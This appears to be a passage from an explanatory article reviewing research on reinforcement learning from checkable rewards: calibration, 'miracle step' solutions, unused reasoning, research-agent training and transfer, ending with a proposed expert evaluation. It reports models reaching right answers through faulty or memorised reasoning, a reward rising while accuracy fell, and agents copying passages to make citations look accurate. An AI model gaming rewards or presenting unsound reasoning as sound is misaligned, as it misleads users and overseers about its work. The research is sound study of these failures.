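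Asking that policy to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced the HotpotQA error from 0.37 to 0.34. The policy with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate 7B model, trained to predict which answers were right, did nearly as well (0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere), but using it means running two models.

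This is a good remedy for short answers, although an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. It's harder to apply to a memo, which contains dozens of claims that would each need a confidence and an answer key. It also misses any consideration the memo leaves out, because there is no claim to assign a probability to.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A reward function that checks only the answer gives this full reward, and the training update makes the invalid method more likely along with the correct answer.

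In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. Four annotators then studied solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The most common fault was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. The strangest was the "miracle step", where a failing derivation suddenly produces the right answer. In one solution, the model tries two pairs of functions that don't satisfy an equation, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks this pair for $n = 1$ and declares the problem solved for every $n$.

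To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems whose solutions were flawed in other ways. The researchers suspect the model had memorized many of the answers before this training began, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

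Their most dramatic figure comes from the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but did so with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. We can learn very little from the 58%, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. With that many attempts, we should expect a large gap between right answers and sound solutions.

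Bigger models make these mistakes too. On 32 problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of the 25 right answers from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. But Mang and colleagues had picked those problems because their own model's reasoning was flawed every time it answered them correctly, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

A different fault is reasoning that the policy writes but doesn't use. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure it by cutting the reasoning off early and forcing an answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the policy's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after all of them. The causal importance of the reasoning is

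$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A policy that is already 95% sure of its answer before it writes anything will score close to zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks with an exact checker. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks. On 17, another model was also less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

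One harmless explanation is that the policy stops relying on reasoning when a task doesn't need any. Training without reasoning worked about equally well on the tasks where both measures ended low, while on the others reasoning added 18 points of accuracy. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, however, reasoning could have helped, but rewarding answers alone hadn't taught the policy how to do it. When Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on written reasoning from a stronger model, final accuracy on these tasks rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples, and the policy made much more use of its reasoning.

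*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends the method. A good argument for its position is that an answer check also works as a noisy check on the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, $J$, the difference between the two rates, is 0.7, and training strongly favours sound reasoning. If the policy has memorized the answer, unsound reasoning might succeed 85% of the time, and $J$ falls to 0.05. The argument is therefore compatible with the miracle steps, because the flawed solutions cluster where the policy can reach the answer without the reasoning.

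Turning a task into a choice or a yes-or-no forecast makes it easier to check partly because fewer answers are possible, but that also makes the answer a weaker test of the reasoning.

The obvious remedy is to reward the reasoning as well. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a 4B judge to score whole solutions against it. Training with this judge raised the share of AIME problems with at least one sound solution from 26.7% to 62.6% and cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer. Gemini both produced the scores used to train the judge and graded the solutions in the final test, an overlap like the one in the experiments of Su and colleagues. Human annotators agreed well with Gemini's verdicts and found no bias towards the new method, so the improvement is probably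 real. But the judge is far from perfect at spotting flawed solutions, which brings back the false positives that an exact checker was meant to avoid.

Developers can avoid some of this problem when a proof can be formal. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes training on logic problems in which the policy submits a proof with its answer and earns a separate reward for each, so a right answer with an unsupported proof loses part of the reward. But these checks don't cover every step that the policy writes in ordinary language, and a recommendation about sepsis alerts has no formal proof.

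### Short answers standing in for long work

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and writes up what it finds. Developers usually train these agents on questions with short answers, such as which architect designed a particular author's house, because a program can check the answers. They hope that an agent that learns to find obscure facts will also write good reports.

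*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) requires a report to be grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources and complete, all at once. In the sepsis example, a short-answer question covers just one of the two false-alert figures, but the hospital's report has to give both, explain why they differ and identify which one describes the nurses' working day.

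Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DR Tulu* that training on short answers doesn't prepare agents to write long reports. They trained an 8B model, DR Tulu, directly on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. At each training step, a language model read several of DR Tulu's reports and the pages it had found, then wrote new grading criteria that separated the better reports from the worse. Some criteria penalised tricks, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. On four report-writing benchmarks, DR Tulu averaged 65.6. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30B agent trained mainly on short answers, averaged 50.0, and two 7B agents also trained mainly on short answers scored below 15.

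The comparison is weaker evidence than the overall scores suggest. The agents started from different base models, and the older ones produced no citations, which one benchmark gives heavy weight to. DR Tulu led Tongyi by 41.8 points on that benchmark and by an average of 6.8 on the other three. That benchmark therefore accounts for about two thirds of the overall lead, and adding citations might close much of the gap.

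Shao and colleagues ran a more controlled test by varying the examples they used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Leaving out the long-form examples lowered scores substantially on all the report benchmarks. Leaving out the short-answer examples hardly changed those scores but reduced accuracy on short questions. Transfer from long tasks to short ones worked better than the reverse. Reinforcement learning on long questions alone raised average accuracy on three short-answer tests from 58.0% to 61.3%, perhaps because writing a report includes finding facts.

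In a follow-up, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained an agent on a mixture of tasks, each with a tree of criteria to satisfy. One version started from the same 30B model as Tongyi's agent:

| Test | What it asks for | Tongyi | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One obscure fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The answer to an expert question | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| Mind2Web 2 | An answer that meets stated conditions, with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
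| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Each agent did better on the kind of work it had practised. The base model can't explain the difference, but other parts of the training might. QUEST learned from examples of Tongyi's research, and GPT-5.2 had polished the final reports for the open-ended tasks, so some of QUEST's writing skill may come from imitating GPT-5.2. Practice on reports also leaves gaps. DR Tulu's score of 1.6 on Mind2Web 2 shows that an agent trained to write well-rounded reports can still fail to meet a list of exact conditions.

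Some results are more favourable to training on short answers. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on question answering scored 43.6 for report quality on DeepResearch Bench, against 42.2 for the best of three other methods. The accuracy of its cited claims improved much more, from about 24% to 32%. This fits the pattern in the other studies, because question answering and report writing both involve looking for evidence, but question answering doesn't involve organising a report.

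### Does the training help with anything else?

The broadest test of transfer comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They took Qwen3-14B-Base and trained it only on mathematics, in two ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning from the final answers. Another learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems. These are the average scores on three groups of four tests:

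| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Both copies improved at mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got much worse at other tasks, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 models released by other teams. They attribute it to reinforcement learning changing the model less, because it works on the model's own responses. Next-word probabilities did shift less under reinforcement learning, but their measure of change inside the network fits the explanation poorly. On the non-reasoning tests, that measure was almost the same for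 both copies (36.9 and 38.2), even though their scores were 32 points apart.

These results suggest that training on checkable tasks doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities, but they are weaker evidence that mathematical reasoning improves those abilities. Most of the non-reasoning gain came from CoQA, a test of questions within a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Most of the gain in other reasoning came from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, but imitation did just as well there. Such low starting scores suggest that the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the apparent transfer may come from learning to give a clear final answer. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its output, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

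None of the twelve tests involves writing a memo, a story or advice. The studies that do look at writing had mixed results. SpyRL's mathematical game made stories worse, while the Baidu team's training on choices, which included some direct reward for writing, made writing better. On knowledge, Damani and colleagues found that training on HotpotQA for correctness raised accuracy there by 23 points, but raised average accuracy on the six other tests by less than one point.

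The alternative is to train on the original task and accept a less reliable reward. Jin and colleagues did this for small web applications. In their method, a model checks each program against a list of required behaviours, and the training update gives more weight to lines of code that probably caused a failure. The trained model passed 41.25% of tests on MiniAppBench, 14.4 points more than with fine-tuning alone. The case for this approach is strongest for tasks such as writing reports, where much of the value lies in parts that a converted question leaves out.

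### How to measure the distortion

Almost all of these studies compare finished models on benchmarks, usually with a language model as grader, which makes it hard to tell when progress on a converted task stops helping with the original one. The training reward can't show when this happens either. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses only rewards that a program computes, and still reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a policy exploits a reward with several parts, Verma advises giving credit for the parts other than correctness only if the answer is correct. That helps when people want the answer itself, but when the original task is to write a memo, a correct answer is only a proxy for the memo's quality. Shao and colleagues, who trained on reports directly, also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean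 better benchmark results.

A direct measurement would have experts grade the original task while training on the converted one is under way. For the sepsis example, it could work like this:

1. Collect real requests for advice from many hospitals and set aside a large share for testing. Convert the rest into questions with definite answers.
2. Train one copy of a model on the converted questions and another on mathematics, using the same amount of computation. The second copy shows how much any reinforcement learning would have helped.
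3. Save both copies after a quarter, half and all of the training, and have each saved version write memos for the test requests.
4. Ask hospital managers and clinicians to compare each memo with one from the untrained model, without telling them which is which. They choose the better memo and separately list wrong claims and missing considerations.
5. At the same points, measure accuracy on converted questions that the policy hasn't seen.

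The number of comparisons matters. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. If experts really prefer the trained model's memos 55% of the time, a study needs about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling that from an even split. Testing two copies at three points would take 4,800 comparisons, or 1,200 hours at fifteen minutes each. That is a lot of expert time, but DR Tulu's final training run used 27,000 GPU hours. Comparing only the final memos would take 400 hours but would miss any decline that followed an earlier improvement.

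Two experts should grade some of the same pairs, since how often they disagree limits how consistent any result can be. Memo length also matters, because experts may prefer longer memos or learn to recognise the trained model by its shorter ones.

If the experts' preference for the trained model's memos rises along with accuracy on the converted questions, and rises more than their preference for memos from the copy trained on mathematics, the conversion is working. If accuracy keeps rising after the preference has peaked, the developer should stop training at the peak. The experts also need to record errors and omissions separately. The model could make fewer false claims while overlooking more of what matters to the hospital, and its memos might then win about half the comparisons throughout training, which would hide both changes.
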